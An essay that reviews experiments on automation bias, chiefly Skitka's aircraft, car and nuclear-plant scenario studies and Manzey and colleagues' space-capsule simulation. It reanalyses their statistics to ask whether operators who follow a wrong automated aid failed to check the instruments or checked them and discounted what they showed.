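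People give rare events too much weight when they read a description of the odds, and too little when they learn the odds from experience. *Testing the somatic marker hypothesis in decisions-from-experience with non-stationary outcome probabilities* gives a simple example. Option A pays £10 with a 10% chance and otherwise nothing, while option B pays £1 for certain, so the two pay the same on average. Most people who read this description choose A, but most people who discover the payoffs by drawing cards or pressing buttons prefer B.

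Experiments on decisions from experience usually involve two buttons on a screen, each with a hidden set of payoffs. *A Description–Experience Framework of the Psychology of Risk* describes the main versions. In some, people press the buttons freely and then make one choice that counts. In others, every press counts. Some experiments also show people what the other button would have paid. Operators who obey an aid and never learn whether it was right get less information than people in any of these experiments.

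*Experience and rationality under risk* reports that the researchers who first described the gap attributed it to small samples and the strong influence of recent outcomes. Someone who tries option A six times has a 53% chance of never seeing the £10, and an operator who uses a 90% reliable aid ten times has a 35% chance of seeing no errors. *Of Black Swans and Tossed Coins* reports the gap for equally likely outcomes, so it is not confined to rare events and could matter at any of the reliabilities that Skitka used.

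However, the gap alone does not favour the aid, because a gauge that is right 90% of the time will also seem perfect to many people after ten readings. Experience would lead people to favour the aid only if they learned about the two sources differently, for instance by blaming the gauge for every unresolved disagreement. Experience can also count against an aid. Participants in the flight-task experiment underestimated their aid, and *Decision-making efficiency with aided information* describes this as common, perhaps because people expect machines to be perfect and react strongly to their errors.

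In *The description-experience gap in the effect of warning reliability on user trust*, Chen, Mishler and colleagues (2018) applied this research to an automated system that helped participants spot phishing emails. Across two experiments, they varied the system's reliability, whether participants received a description of it, and whether they received feedback. Feedback improved the match between trust and reliability on both objective measures and participants' own ratings, while the description affected only the ratings.

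This is a serious worry for a method that relies on descriptions and imagined decisions. Skitka's participants may have reported what they thought a sensible pilot would do rather than what they would do themselves. But the phishing task had no instrument that competed with the aid, and descriptions had more influence in other research. *Do People Trust AI Assistants Even When They Are Consistently Wrong?* (2026) cites several experiments in which people relied more on a system after being told it was more accurate or seeing it perform better.

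People can also know the percentages and still use them badly. *Adapting to the algorithm* (Liang, Sloane and colleagues, 2022) describes an experiment by Arkes and colleagues in which people judged from three grades whether a student had earned honours. The simple rule of answering yes for two or more As was right 70% of the time. Some participants were told that people who tried to beat the rule did much worse, but most still departed from it, and did so more when they received feedback.

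Zonca, Giampino and colleagues (2026), in *Adaptive yet suboptimal integration of advice in decision-making*, found a similar problem among 89 participants who judged the direction of moving dots. After each judgement, participants saw an artificial adviser's answer and confidence, then gave a final answer. The researchers compared how far participants moved towards the adviser's answer with how far they would have moved if they had made the best use of the available information. Participants gave their own judgement too much weight and often failed to apply what they knew about an adviser's general accuracy to the particular case. Both errors persisted in a second experiment, in which participants received descriptions of the adviser's record and their own.

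These results partly support Skitka's method, because they show that stating a percentage doesn't force people to use it correctly. But in both experiments people weighed a source against their own judgement, whereas in her stories both sources are external and their percentages appear in the same sentence. A participant can be right every time the percentages differ by picking the larger one, without thinking about computers or gauges.

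Stating the percentages would also correct any false beliefs about the gauge's reliability, but such beliefs are not discounting. The main objection to drawing conclusions from the stories alone is that operators may know the figure but fail to use it when the aid contradicts the gauge, and a question that repeats the figure may remind them to use it.

### Why a preference for the aid would not settle it

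If participants had consistently preferred the computer, that would not have proved discounting either. In the stories, the computer monitors all the systems of the aircraft, car or reactor, while each gauge shows one quantity. Skitka never told participants whether the sources used separate sensors, so they could reasonably have assumed that the computer had already taken the gauge readings into account, along with much other data.

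That assumption should not change a simple choice if participants accept the stated reliabilities. When a question has two possible answers and the sources disagree, exactly one source is right. The more reliable source is right more often in these disagreements, even if the two share sensors, and equally reliable sources are each right half the time. The computer's percentage already includes any benefit from its extra data. But participants may not work this out, or may think that the percentage understates the computer's accuracy in an emergency. They would then prefer the computer because they thought it was better informed. An experimenter who wants to estimate weights from people's confidence also has to state that the sources are independent, for the reason shown by the example of the plant with three sensors.

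A convincing test would need to meet all of these conditions:

| Condition | What it rules out |
|---|---|
| Participants can report both readings and what they mean | failure to check, looking without seeing, misreading |
| The sources are equally reliable, and participants know it | preferring the aid because it is, or seems, more accurate |
| Participants know that the sources make independent errors | assuming that the aid has already used the gauge's data |
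| Each source calls for action equally often, and both kinds of mistake cost the same | preferring to act, or fearing one mistake more |
| The same message appears under an aid's label and an instrument's label | reacting to its wording or position, or distrusting the gauge whatever contradicts it |
| The experimenter estimates a weight for each person | opposite preferences that cancel out in the average |
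| The experimenter sets a limit in advance below which an effect counts as absent | treating an imprecise result as proof of no effect |

The label swap is the only condition that tests whether automation is the cause. *Explainability does not mitigate the negative impact of incorrect AI advice* describes a related design in which 370 students assessed job applicants' résumés. Some received no advice, while others received advice from an AI system or a human, each of which was sometimes wrong. A test of discounting has to compare the AI label with an instrument label instead, because people may have particular reasons to trust or distrust a human.

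Individual weights matter because people learn about automation in different ways. *How do humans learn about the reliability of automation?* (Strickland, Farrell and colleagues, 2024) reanalyses three experiments in which 240 students classified ships with an automated aid's advice. After each ship, the students estimated the chance that the aid's next answer would be correct. Their estimates moved towards the aid's true reliability but lagged behind it, and were strongly affected by the latest outcome.

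The model that fitted best overall assumes that a person keeps two running estimates of reliability, and that each moves part of the way towards the latest outcome. In one condition, the slow estimate moved about 3% of the way and the fast one about 35%. From a starting point of 80%, a single error would lower the slow estimate to 78% and the fast one to 52%. The model uses the slow estimate unless the two are far apart. But among the students whose data clearly favoured one model, a model with no learning fitted best for between 7% and 47%, depending on the condition. Experimenters therefore cannot assume that people given the same practice have all learned the same reliability.

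### A label-swap experiment

Suppose each participant runs two simulated plants. In both, a flow gauge and a second source each show whether coolant flow is low or normal. The second source has the same display in both plants, but it is labelled as a diagnostic computer in one and as another gauge in the other. Half the participants start with each plant, so the experimenter can also compare people who have seen only one label and have had less chance to guess the experiment's purpose.

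Participants learn that the two sources have separate sensors and make independent errors. They then practise on 50 events in each plant, with feedback. Both sources are right on 32 events, only the flow gauge on eight, only the second source on eight, and neither on two. Each source is therefore right 80% of the time overall, and half the time when the two disagree. Practice ends with several events on which both are right, so that a recent error does not reduce trust in one of them. Half the participants also receive the 80% figures in writing. Everyone then estimates how reliable each source is, so that the experimenter can check that the two seem equally reliable.

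In the main part, participants type in both readings, then state the chance that the pump has failed and decide whether to shut it down. The second source indicates a failure in half the conflicts, and the flow gauge does in the other half. A needless shutdown carries the same penalty as a missed failure. During half the conflicts, participants also track a moving target. In some events, they see only one source.

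When a flow gauge and a computer that are each right 80% of the time disagree, a neutral person gives each a 50% chance of being right. Someone who gives the computer 60% is answering as if the gauge had a weight of about 0.71 instead of 1. Events where only one source appears help to explain why. If the same person gives the computer an 86% chance of being right when it appears alone, overestimating the computer accounts for the whole effect. If they give it 80% alone but 60% against the gauge, they are devaluing the gauge.

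The result would support discounting if people gave the flow gauge clearly less weight when it disagreed with the computer than when it disagreed with the second gauge, while judging the second source equally reliable on its own under both labels. A difference of up to 0.1 could reasonably count as negligible, since a person who gives a 90% gauge a weight of 0.9 treats it as an 88% gauge. The result would count against discounting if the 95% confidence interval for the average difference lay entirely between −0.1 and 0.1, with and without the written figures and the tracking task. An interval that crossed either limit would leave the question open. If the difference in weight had a standard deviation of 0.4 across people, the experiment would need about 250 participants in each group to have a 95% chance of showing a negligible difference when there is no effect, compared with the 70 participants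 in total in Skitka's aircraft experiment.

If people discounted the gauge only when the written figures were absent, that would suggest that Skitka's stories had removed the effect by stating the percentages. If they discounted it only during tracking, workload would be the more likely cause. The average difference could also be zero because some people discount the gauge when it conflicts with a computer and others do the opposite. To detect this, the experimenter could check whether each person's difference in the odd-numbered conflicts predicts their difference in the even-numbered ones.

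This experiment would not show how often people discount instruments at work, because typing in the readings makes them pay more attention than they otherwise might. It also presents the computer's output as a reading, whereas real aids often recommend a response. Another version could have the second source recommend shutting down or continuing to operate, under both labels. If people then devalued the flow gauge equally under both labels, but had not done so when the second source gave only readings, the cause would be the recommendation rather than the automation.

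## The three scenario experiments with equal salience

In three experiments, Skitka gave 200 students written scenarios in which a computer and a set of gauges disagreed. The scenarios were set in an aircraft, a car and a nuclear power plant. On average, the students did not favour the computer in any of the experiments. She concluded that people who follow wrong automated instructions have usually failed to check the gauges, rather than checked them and discounted what they showed. Her results are good evidence against a large discount, but they are quite compatible with a small one.

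### The stories and the choices

In the aircraft story, 70 students imagined that they were airline pilots who hear a big bang, smell smoke and find the aircraft hard to handle. The flight management computer flashes a message that engine 1 is on fire and recommends turning it off. The gauges show that engine 1 is normal and engine 2 is failing. The aircraft has only two engines, so a pilot who turns off the wrong one may not reach an airport.

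Participants first had to pass a quiz on what each source was recommending. They then made 18 choices about the same emergency, one for each combination of the computer's reliability (90%, 80% or 50%), the gauges' reliability (the same three levels) and the distance to the nearest airport (close or far). For example, one question asked which engine they would turn off if the computer was right 50% of the time, the gauges were right 80% of the time and the airport was far away.

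Each person's average score could range from +1 (always following the computer) to −1 (always following the gauges). A score of 0.2 means the person followed the computer 60% of the time.

In the aircraft story, both sources called for action, but in the other two stories one source reported a problem while the other indicated that all was well. Each of the 69 students in the car experiment read one of two versions of a story in which they were driving home late in a new luxury car. In one version, a computerised voice repeats that the engine is overheating because there is no oil pressure and recommends stopping immediately, but the gauges are normal. In the other, the gauges show a high temperature and a problem with the oil pressure, but the computer finds nothing wrong, even when the driver presses a button to make it check. The 18 choices combined the same reliabilities as before with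 either a safe, familiar neighbourhood or an unsafe part of town, so stopping was more dangerous in half of them.

The nuclear story, which 61 students read, attached the risk to the opposite choice. The student is a shift supervisor, and the computer sounds an alarm, reports a coolant failure and recommends an emergency shutdown, while the gauges show nothing wrong. A second version again reversed the two sources. A shutdown could cut off electricity to thousands of residents for hours. In half the choices, failing to shut down an overheating reactor could release harmful radioactivity, and in the other half it posed no health hazard. Skitka dropped the 50% reliability level here because the effects of reliability had been so stable in the first two experiments.

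| Story | Students | Average score | Standard deviation | 95% interval for the average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Aircraft | 70 | 0.01 | 0.35 | −0.07 to 0.09 |
| Car | 69 | −0.01 | 0.51 | −0.13 to 0.11 |
| Nuclear plant | 61 | 0.04 | 0.63 | −0.12 to 0.20 |

Skitka gives the averages and standard deviations, and the intervals follow from them.

Her report is inconsistent about two details of the design. It gives the highest reliability as 99% in some places and 90% in others, though the sample questions use 90%. This makes no difference when the two sources are equally reliable, but if the figure was 99%, the choices between unequally reliable sources could have revealed only more extreme discounts. She also writes that students made 18 choices in the nuclear experiment, but two levels each of computer reliability, gauge reliability and risk give eight. Her statistics fit eight choices, because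 with that number her test of how the two versions differed implies a gap of 0.74 between their averages, which is the gap she reports. With 18 choices, the implied gap would be about 0.5.

### Following the higher percentage

In the aircraft experiment, students' choices moved towards the computer as its stated reliability rose, and towards the gauges as theirs rose. The distance to the airport made no difference. Skitka reports that when the stated reliabilities differed, the "vast proportion" of students followed the source with the higher one. When they were equal, the average choice leaned slightly towards the computer at each level, but never by a statistically significant amount.

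This last result does not show that the overall average is "statistically equivalent to zero", as Skitka describes it, because the test only failed to find a difference. With 70 students, an average of up to about 0.24, which means that 62% of choices favoured the computer, could have missed significance if each student gave the same answer for both distances to the airport.

The unequal choices are better evidence for her conclusion. If nearly all the students followed gauges that were 90% accurate over a computer that was 80% accurate, hardly any of them gave the gauges a weight below about 0.63.

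A smaller discount could not explain the errors in the flight task. Even a typical student who thought the gauges were only 99% reliable would have needed a weight below about 0.33 to follow the aid. So if the aircraft story measures the same tendency, any discount the students applied in the flight task was probably too small to account for their errors, even if the average preference was not exactly zero.

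### What an average near zero rules out

The average scores are harder to interpret because different ways of choosing can produce the same score. The table shows what several kinds of people would score on average if they had no preference between acting and doing nothing.

| How the person chooses | 18 choices (aircraft and car) | 8 choices (nuclear plant) |
|---|---|---|
| Follows the more reliable source and tosses a coin at ties | 0 | 0 |
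| Follows the more reliable source and sides with the computer at every tie | 0.33 | 0.50 |
| Gives the gauges a weight of 0.8 | 0.22 | 0.50 |
| Gives the gauges a weight of 0.5 | 0.44 | 1.00 |

The two discounters in the table toss a coin when both sources are right half the time. The same discount produces higher scores in the nuclear experiment because that experiment has no 50% level. A discount can show up in three of its four reliability pairings, compared with three of nine in the other experiments. In both designs, a weight of 0.8 affects only the ties.

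The aircraft experiment rules out a moderate discount shared by all students. If every student had given the gauges a weight of 0.8, the average would have been about 0.22, well above the top of the interval. But if about two in five students had given them that weight and the rest had been neutral, the average would have been about 0.09, which is inside the interval. About one in five students could instead have given them a weight of 0.5. The interval for the nuclear experiment allows similar proportions.

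These limits also assume that nobody leaned towards the gauges. If equal numbers of students leaned each way by the same amount, the average would be zero even if nobody was neutral. Something like this may have happened in the aircraft experiment, because its most common scores were −0.33 and 0.33 rather than zero. Skitka interprets the two peaks as a sign that some people systematically prefer automated information and others prefer gauges.

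Simple arithmetic explains the peaks at 0.33 and −0.33. Of the 18 choices, six were ties, six had a more reliable computer and six had more reliable gauges. A student who always follows the more reliable source scores +6 when the computer is more reliable and −6 when the gauges are, which cancel out. If that student also sides with the computer at every tie, the total is 6 out of 18, or 0.33. Always siding with the gauges at ties gives −0.33. If half the students had used each rule, the standard deviation would have been about 0.33, close to the 0.35 that Skitka found.

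Students who tossed a coin at each tie would have produced a different pattern. They would have scored exactly zero 31% of the time and landed on either peak only 3% of the time. Many students therefore seem to have broken ties consistently, although this doesn't show why.

The computer always reported a fire in engine 1, while the gauges always showed engine 2 failing. A student who chose engine 1 at every tie might have trusted computers, thought that the smell of smoke fitted a fire, or even picked the first answer on the page. Running the story again with the engines and faults swapped would have helped to separate these possibilities.

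Ties also don't measure how strong a preference is. A student who trusts the computer very slightly more than equally reliable gauges will choose it every time, just like a student who gives the gauges a weight of 0.7. Even if every student at the upper peak discounted the gauges, most could have discounted them by a trivial amount.

Someone who discounts the gauges much more heavily could also score 0.33. Suppose a student follows the computer whenever it is right at least 80% of the time, however reliable the gauges are, and follows the gauges when the computer is right only half the time. This student follows the computer in 12 of the 18 choices, which gives 0.33. But if many students had done this, they would often have followed a computer that is right 80% of the time over gauges that are right 90% of the time, which is hard to reconcile with Skitka's description of the results.

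*Learning from an Unknown DGP* (2026), a separate experiment on how people revise their beliefs after an AI recommendation, estimated how much weight each participant gave the recommendation when it contradicted their prior belief, with zero meaning that they did not move towards it at all. People gave the AI about 0.07 more weight for every 20 percentage points of accuracy they believed it had, and those who were more confident in their prior gave it less. In the scenario experiments, the stated percentages should have removed differences in believed accuracy if students accepted them. A student who doubted the figure for the gauges could have favoured the computer at ties without discounting anything.

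### The preference for action

In the nuclear experiment, the average score was 0.36 when the computer recommended a shutdown and −0.38 when the gauges indicated one. Students in the two groups behaved almost identically, shutting the reactor down in about 68% of choices in the first group and 69% in the second. Shutting down meant following the computer in the first group and the gauges in the second, so the opposite scores need not mean opposite attitudes to the computer.

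Because the groups read reversed versions, comparing their average scores separates a preference for the computer from a preference for shutting down. A preference for the computer raises both averages, while a preference for shutting down raises the first and lowers the second. The midpoint of the averages, 0.36 and −0.38, is −0.01, so there was practically no preference for the computer. Half the distance between them, 0.37, measures the preference for shutting down.

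This preference was strong compared with the effect of reliability. Skitka's statistics imply that raising either source's reliability from 80% to 90% changed the average score by about 0.3, while switching which source called for the shutdown changed it by 0.74. They also imply that students shut down about half the time when an 80% reliable source reported a failure and a 90% reliable source did not, whether the less reliable source was the computer or the gauges. Because the rate was similar in both cases, the computer case alone is not strong evidence of discounting.

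The individual scores in this experiment were spread evenly from −1 to 1. Skitka cites the spread in these experiments as evidence that people differ in which source they prefer. However, a preference for acting would produce some of the spread by itself, because a student who shut the reactor down every time would score 1 in one group and −1 in the other. Each student read only one version, so we cannot tell from an individual score whether that student trusted the computer or preferred to act.

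The car experiment shows in more detail how the preference for action interacts with reliability. The next table covers the students whose computer advised them to stop, and each row contains three reliability pairings.

| More reliable source | Choices that followed the computer and stopped the car |
|---|---|
| Computer | 69%, 72% and 80% |
| Neither | 59%, 65% and 66% |
| Gauges | 21%, 33% and 44% |

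Skitka found a preference for action in eight of the nine pairings. The exception was a 50% reliable computer against 90% reliable gauges, when students followed the gauges about equally often whether the gauges called for stopping or driving on. The share who stopped on the computer's advice fell from 80% when it was much more reliable than the gauges to 21% when it was much less reliable. Skitka's claim that people preferred to act "irrespective of the relative reliability" of the source recommending it is therefore too strong.

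Risk affected the preference in both experiments. Students were more inclined to stop the car in the safe neighbourhood, but showed no clear preference in the unsafe one, where stopping could put them in danger. In the nuclear plant scenario, they shut the plant down in about 75% of choices when a failure could release radioactivity and about 62% when it couldn't (estimated from Skitka's test statistics). In the aircraft story, turning off the wrong engine was dangerous whichever source was mistaken, so the distance to the airport gave no reason to favour either source.

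The students leaned in a sensible direction, toward avoiding the worse error, though Skitka calls this an action bias and treats it as a departure from rational choice. Like Dev in the example of the six operators, they could be right to shut down a plant that was probably working. On the same assumptions, with an 80% computer reporting a failure and 90% gauges showing none, shutting down is the better choice if a missed failure is more than 2.25 times as bad as a needless shutdown. Many people would think a release of radioactivity is worse than a power cut by much more than that. The story gave students no figures for the harm from either error, so we can't tell from their choices whether they were too eager to act.

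It is also unclear whether the students preferred to act or believed the source that reported a problem, because in both stories the source that called for action was the only one that had detected anything wrong. A student might reasonably think that a gauge showing high temperature has picked something up, and that a computer that finds no fault may have missed it. A single percentage for each source does not separate false alarms from missed problems. To distinguish the two explanations, an experimenter would need a story in which the right response to a reported fault was to leave the equipment alone.

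### Unequal groups

Skitka writes that half the students read each version of the car and nuclear stories, but judging by her figures, the groups were unequal. In the car experiment, each student made two choices for every reliability pairing, one for each neighbourhood, so a student's average for a pairing could only be −1, 0 or 1. The group's average must therefore be a whole number divided by the number of students in the group. All nine averages for the students whose computer urged them to stop fit a group of 47. For example, 0.319 is 15 divided by 47. That leaves 22 students for the other version.

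This affects the overall average because the larger group had the version in which a preference for acting looks like a preference for the computer. The 47 students in that group averaged about 0.13, so the other 22 must have averaged about −0.31 to produce the reported −0.01. Weighting the two versions equally changes the overall average to about −0.09, with a 95% interval of roughly −0.21 to 0.03, which suggests, if anything, a preference for the gauges.

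The nuclear averages imply groups of about 35 and 26. Weighting the groups equally changes the overall average from 0.04 to −0.01, with an interval of roughly −0.14 to 0.12. If we again assume that nobody leaned towards the gauges, at most about a quarter of the students could have had a gauge weight of 0.8, compared with two in five under the uncorrected average. The unequal groups therefore made Skitka's evidence against discounting look weaker than it was.

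### The preference for action in the flight task

Commission errors in the flight task could have the same cause, because the aid always prompted students to press a button, while the gauges often showed that no press was needed. If so, the students would not have needed any special trust in automation to follow its prompts.

The preference for action probably explains some of the flight-task errors but is unlikely to explain most of them. Students in the flight task followed about 65% of the aid's wrong instructions. In the car story, when the computer recommended stopping and the gauges were more reliable, students followed the computer in only 21%, 33% and 44% of choices, even though its advice was to act. The gauges in the flight task were perfectly accurate, so anyone who had read them should have found the aid's wrong instructions even easier to resist.

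The comparison is inexact because pressing an extra button in a simulation is much less trouble than abandoning a car at night. People might be tempted to take such an easy action even when it is probably unnecessary.

A preference for action cannot explain some commission errors, because the instruments and the aid both called for action, as in the aircraft story. When three gauges went into the red together, the correct response was to press the reset button, but the aid sometimes told participants to press a different one. Skitka notes that people tended to obey the aid, even though they had correctly used the reset button many times before.

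Failure to check remains a better general explanation, because it covers both needless and wrong actions. The two explanations can also work together, since a person who believes that pressing a button can do little harm has less reason to read a gauge first.

### Personality and the choice of source

Skitka looked for traits that might explain why some students followed the computer more than others. The students completed the Revised NEO Personality Inventory, which measures five broad traits such as conscientiousness, and the Need for Cognitive Closure scale, which measures how much people want a definite answer. The closure scale gives a total score and five subscale scores.

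Each experiment produced one significant correlation, with a different characteristic each time. Students who followed the computer more were more closed-minded in the aircraft experiment (a correlation of .26), less tolerant of ambiguity in the car experiment (.26), and keener on order in the nuclear experiment (.27). Each correlation explains at most about 7% of the variation in choices. With 11 scores tested per experiment, chance would produce at least one significant result in 43% of such experiments if the scores were independent.

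All three characteristics come from the closure scale, and their correlations are in the same direction. This hints that people who dislike uncertainty may find a computer's definite answer appealing. But none of the correlations recurred in another experiment, and in the car and nuclear stories, following the computer meant acting for some students and doing nothing for others. Skitka reasonably draws no firm conclusion about personality.

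### From written choices to real controls

The students were not trained pilots or reactor supervisors, and nothing happened to them if they chose wrongly. A pilot may have spent years learning which gauges to trust, or years flying with a computer that was almost always right. Either could matter more, so we can't tell from these results whether professionals would discount gauges more or less than students do. The stories also stated percentages that a pilot might not recall in an emergency, and they left out the workload and time pressure of the flight task. The results are therefore only indirect evidence that people in the flight task failed to check the gauges.

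No one seems to have published a replication of the three scenario experiments. They are easy to overlook because the catalogue abstract of Skitka's report describes only the flight-task experiment.

The closest later work is on government decisions. Alon-Barkat and Busuioc gave participants a prediction of a teacher's performance that contradicted other evidence about the teacher, and varied whether the prediction came from an algorithm or a human expert. Participants were no more inclined to follow the algorithm than the expert. A second study repeated this finding, and a third, with civil servants, supported it.

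These studies show that Skitka's result extends beyond engines and gauges, and beyond students. They do not test discounting directly, because they compared the algorithm with a human expert. If people undervalued the other evidence equally whether an algorithm or an expert contradicted it, the comparison would show no difference. The problem would then be how people take advice, rather than automation.

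Alon-Barkat and Busuioc also found that the content of a prediction could matter more than its source. In their second study, participants were more likely to follow advice that predicted poor performance for a teacher from a negatively stereotyped ethnic minority, and whether the advice came from an algorithm or a human made no significant difference. They did not find this pattern among the civil servants, and suggest that a recent benefits scandal had made officials more aware of discrimination. In the car and nuclear experiments, what a source recommended also affected choices more than whether the source was a computer.

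Skitka considers the absence of discounting her most encouraging result. If people had devalued the gauges even after seeing them, she writes, a remedy would have been very difficult, perhaps impossible, to design. Because they did not, she hopes that better displays and training will make people notice the gauges and then decide sensibly. She is too pessimistic about discounting, since people who undervalue a gauge might learn to trust it from feedback on whether the gauge or the aid was right in past disagreements. She may also be too optimistic that displays and training can fix failure to check.

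Her own second experiment shows how hard it can be to get people to check. In it, 144 students did the flight task alone or in pairs. Skitka told one group that they could verify the aid's instructions and another that they must. A third group learned about omission and commission errors and how to avoid them, and also had to verify every instruction. For half the participants, the word "Verify" appeared with each of the aid's messages.

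The group that could verify made an average of 3.84 commission errors out of six, and the group that had to verify made 3.31, which was not a significant improvement. Only the group that learned about the errors did significantly better, with 2.59. Neither the "Verify" prompt nor a second crew member made any difference. Students may have ignored the order to verify, or they may have looked at the gauges and followed the aid anyway. The scenario experiments make the first explanation more likely, but the flight task did not record whether students looked at the gauges.

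## What people check and remember before following wrong advice

Unlike the flight task, Manzey and colleagues' simulation logged which readings each person opened before accepting a wrong diagnosis. Participants had to click on a reading to see it. In a second experiment, the researchers also stopped the simulation right after the decision and asked people what they had seen. Only one of the 11 people who followed the aid's wrong diagnosis in that experiment could describe the evidence against it.

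### A simulation that logs every check

The simulation, AutoCAMS 2.0, represents the life-support system of a remote space capsule. The system automatically keeps oxygen, cabin pressure, carbon dioxide, temperature and humidity within range until a fault occurs. There are nine possible faults, including blocked, leaking or stuck valves and a defective sensor. An alarm comes on when a fault occurs, and the participant has to identify the fault and order the right repair. The repair takes a minute, during which the participant controls the affected system by hand. If they order the wrong repair, the alarm stays red.

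For each fault, Manzey and colleagues worked out in advance which readings a person had to open to be certain of the diagnosis. The simplest faults required two readings, and the hardest also required two test actions, because two different faults would otherwise look the same. Participants also had to record the carbon dioxide level every minute and click on an icon that appeared about twice a minute.

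The aid announced a diagnosis along with the alarm. One version gave only the diagnosis, a second added a list of actions to take, and a third carried out those actions itself once the participant had confirmed the diagnosis. In the first experiment, 14 engineering students worked with each version and another 14 had no aid. All 56 had spent four and a half hours learning the system and passed a test on its faults. The experimenters told the aided students that the aid was highly reliable but not perfect, and warned them to check each diagnosis before ordering a repair.

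The aid then diagnosed 18 faults in a row correctly. Aided students got nearly all of these right and were faster than the unaided group, which got about 91% right. The aid's diagnosis of the next fault was wrong.

### The first wrong diagnosis

Eighteen of the 42 aided students (43%) accepted the wrong diagnosis. The rate was 43% with the version that gave only a diagnosis, 50% with the version that also listed actions and 36% with the version that carried them out, but the differences were not statistically significant. Of the 14 students without an aid, 13 identified the same fault correctly.

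Both groups had to diagnose the same fault from the same readings, so the unaided group provides the comparison for commission errors that Skitka's flight task lacked. At the unaided group's error rate, the aided students would have made about three errors instead of 18 (exact test for the difference, p ≈ 0.02). The aid's wrong diagnosis therefore probably caused most of their errors.

According to the log, seven of the 18 had skipped at least part of the necessary check. The other 11 had opened everything they needed to see that the aid was wrong, but followed its advice anyway. This appears to support the discounting hypothesis, since most of the errors came from people who had opened the evidence against the advice.

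Two earlier experiments with essentially the same task had suggested that people follow wrong advice because they fail to check it. A wrong diagnosis was followed by 21% of participants in one (Bahner, Hüper and Manzey, 2008) and 75% in the other (Bahner, Elepfandt and Manzey, 2008). According to Manzey and colleagues, those who followed the aid had generally not verified its diagnoses properly, and only a minority of those who had checked everything made the error. The 2012 result may be consistent with this. If all 24 students who rejected the wrong diagnosis had also opened every necessary reading, the 11 who accepted it would be only 31% of those who checked fully.

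Manzey and colleagues argue that the 11 students had looked at the readings without taking them in. They base this on the average time students spent on each reading. While the aid was right, students who would later follow its wrong diagnosis spent about as long on each reading as those who would reject it. When the diagnosis was wrong, those who rejected it slowed down sharply, as one would expect if they had found something that didn't fit, but those who accepted it spent no longer than usual.

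This is suggestive, but the comparison covers all the students who followed the aid, including the seven whose checks were incomplete, so some of the 11 may have slowed down. A discounter might not have slowed down either, because someone confident in the aid can notice a low flow, assume there is some explanation and move on. A defective sensor, one of the nine possible faults in this simulation, would have been a plausible explanation.

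Manzey and colleagues also consider it unlikely that the students misunderstood the readings, because they were well trained and the readings clearly contradicted the aid. The unaided group's success supports this view for most of the errors. But trained students still made mistakes without an aid. In the first block, before anyone had one, the four groups misdiagnosed between 13% and 19% of faults at the first attempt. Manzey and colleagues accept that the first experiment was not conclusive, so they ran a second.

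### Asking people what they had seen

In the second experiment, 88 engineering students, divided into four groups of 22, used the version of the aid that carried out repairs itself. The aid gave two groups five correct diagnoses before the critical wrong one, and gave the other two groups 20. One group in each pair had also seen the aid fail at the start of the session. All the students expected five half-hour blocks, so they could not tell when the experiment was about to end.

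The simulation stopped as soon as a student accepted or rejected the critical diagnosis. The student then filled in a questionnaire about what the aid had diagnosed, which readings they had opened and how the most important readings compared with one another. Manzey and colleagues could check the answers against the log.

| What the log and the questionnaire showed | Students who followed the wrong diagnosis |
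|---|---|
| Had not opened everything necessary | 6 |
| Had opened everything but could not correctly report it | 4 |
| Had opened everything and could report the contradiction | 1 |
| Total | 11 |

Of the four who could not correctly report what they had opened, three remembered the nitrogen flow as normal when it had been much lower. The fourth could not recall how two readings compared, although the log showed that both had been open. The one student who could report the contradiction gave no clear reason for following the aid. He may have discounted the readings, or he may have had a reason unrelated to how much he believed them, like Dev or Erik in the example of the six operators.

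One in 11 is 9%, but with so few errors the 95% confidence interval runs from almost zero to 41%. The experiment therefore shows that discounting is not the usual cause of such errors, at least under Manzey and colleagues' definitions, but it does not show that discounting is rare. Of the five students who had opened everything, one could report the contradiction, and the interval is even wider, from about 1% to 72%.

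Of the 77 students who rejected the wrong diagnosis, 73 could recall the necessary readings they had checked. Together with one student who followed the aid, that makes about 74 who knew what the evidence showed. The rate of following the aid among them was therefore 1.4%, with an upper limit of about 7%. Even if the four students who followed the aid and had wrong or missing memories had also registered the contradiction and overruled it, the rate would be only five of about 78, or 6%.

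This is much stronger evidence against a large, widespread discount than the figure of one in 11. It doesn't rule out a small one, because the readings were close to conclusive. By the weight formula, a student who thought that the readings together were right 99% of the time and the aid 95% would have followed the aid only if they gave the readings less than about 0.64 of their proper weight. A student who gave them 0.8 would have rejected the diagnosis like everyone else.

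Some of the six incomplete checks could also reflect discounting. A student might have opened one reading that did not fit the aid's diagnosis, decided that the aid was probably right and stopped checking. The log would then show only an incomplete check, even though the student had discounted a reading. Manzey and colleagues do not report which readings the six students opened or in what order. Since most diagnoses depended on a combination of readings, a student who stopped early may instead have seen nothing that clearly contradicted the aid.

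### What a wrong memory shows

Manzey and colleagues conclude that the three students who recalled a normal nitrogen flow had opened the reading without paying attention to it. Like the operator Carol, the students may instead have misread it as agreeing with the aid.

Discounting could produce the same answer. A student could have seen that the flow was low, followed the aid anyway, and later remembered the reading as consistent with that decision. The questionnaire would wrongly classify that student as having looked without seeing.

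Only about 5% of the 77 students who rejected the diagnosis failed to recall the readings, compared with four of the five who had checked fully but followed the aid. The questionnaire was therefore not too hard, and ordinary forgetting is a poor explanation for the four failures. But the students who rejected the diagnosis had good reason to remember the reading that had changed their minds. Most of them also knew the correct fault, so they could work out a reading they had forgotten. Students who had accepted the aid's diagnosis would get the wrong answer if they worked backwards in the same way. We would therefore expect this difference in recall even if students in both groups were partly guessing.

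Professional pilots also make this kind of memory error. In *Automation Bias* (1998), Mosier, Skitka and colleagues had pilots of highly computerised airliners fly simulated flights in which the automation sometimes failed. When the pilots later described how they made their decisions, they were likely to "remember" expected cues that had not been there.

Aviation Today describes what appears to be the same study. Pilots flew from Los Angeles to San Francisco with displays much like those of a Boeing 747-400, and at one point the warning system gave a false warning of an engine fire. Almost all the pilots shut down an engine, although the experimenters had reminded them during their preparation that there were five other indicators of an engine fire.

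These false memories are easier to interpret in one respect than the students' memories of the nitrogen flow. If a pilot remembers a fire indication that never appeared, the pilot must have misread another display or made up the cue afterwards. But the memory does not show whether the pilot checked the other indicators before shutting down the engine, because a pilot who never looked at them could remember a confirming cue, and so could one who looked and overruled them. The pilots were also probably recalling events after a longer delay, since they were looking back on a flight, while Manzey and colleagues asked their questions immediately. People's accounts of what they saw are therefore weak evidence for either explanation unless there is also a record from the time of the decision.

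Eye tracking would record what people check better than clicks do. A click shows only that a reading was on the screen for up to ten seconds, and a student could have spent that time looking at the carbon dioxide display. But eye tracking cannot show whether people take in what they look at. Manzey and colleagues cite a 2007 simulator study by Sarter, Mumaw and Wickens in which pilots looked at the indicator for their flight management system's mode, apparently without registering what it showed, and still made a mode error.

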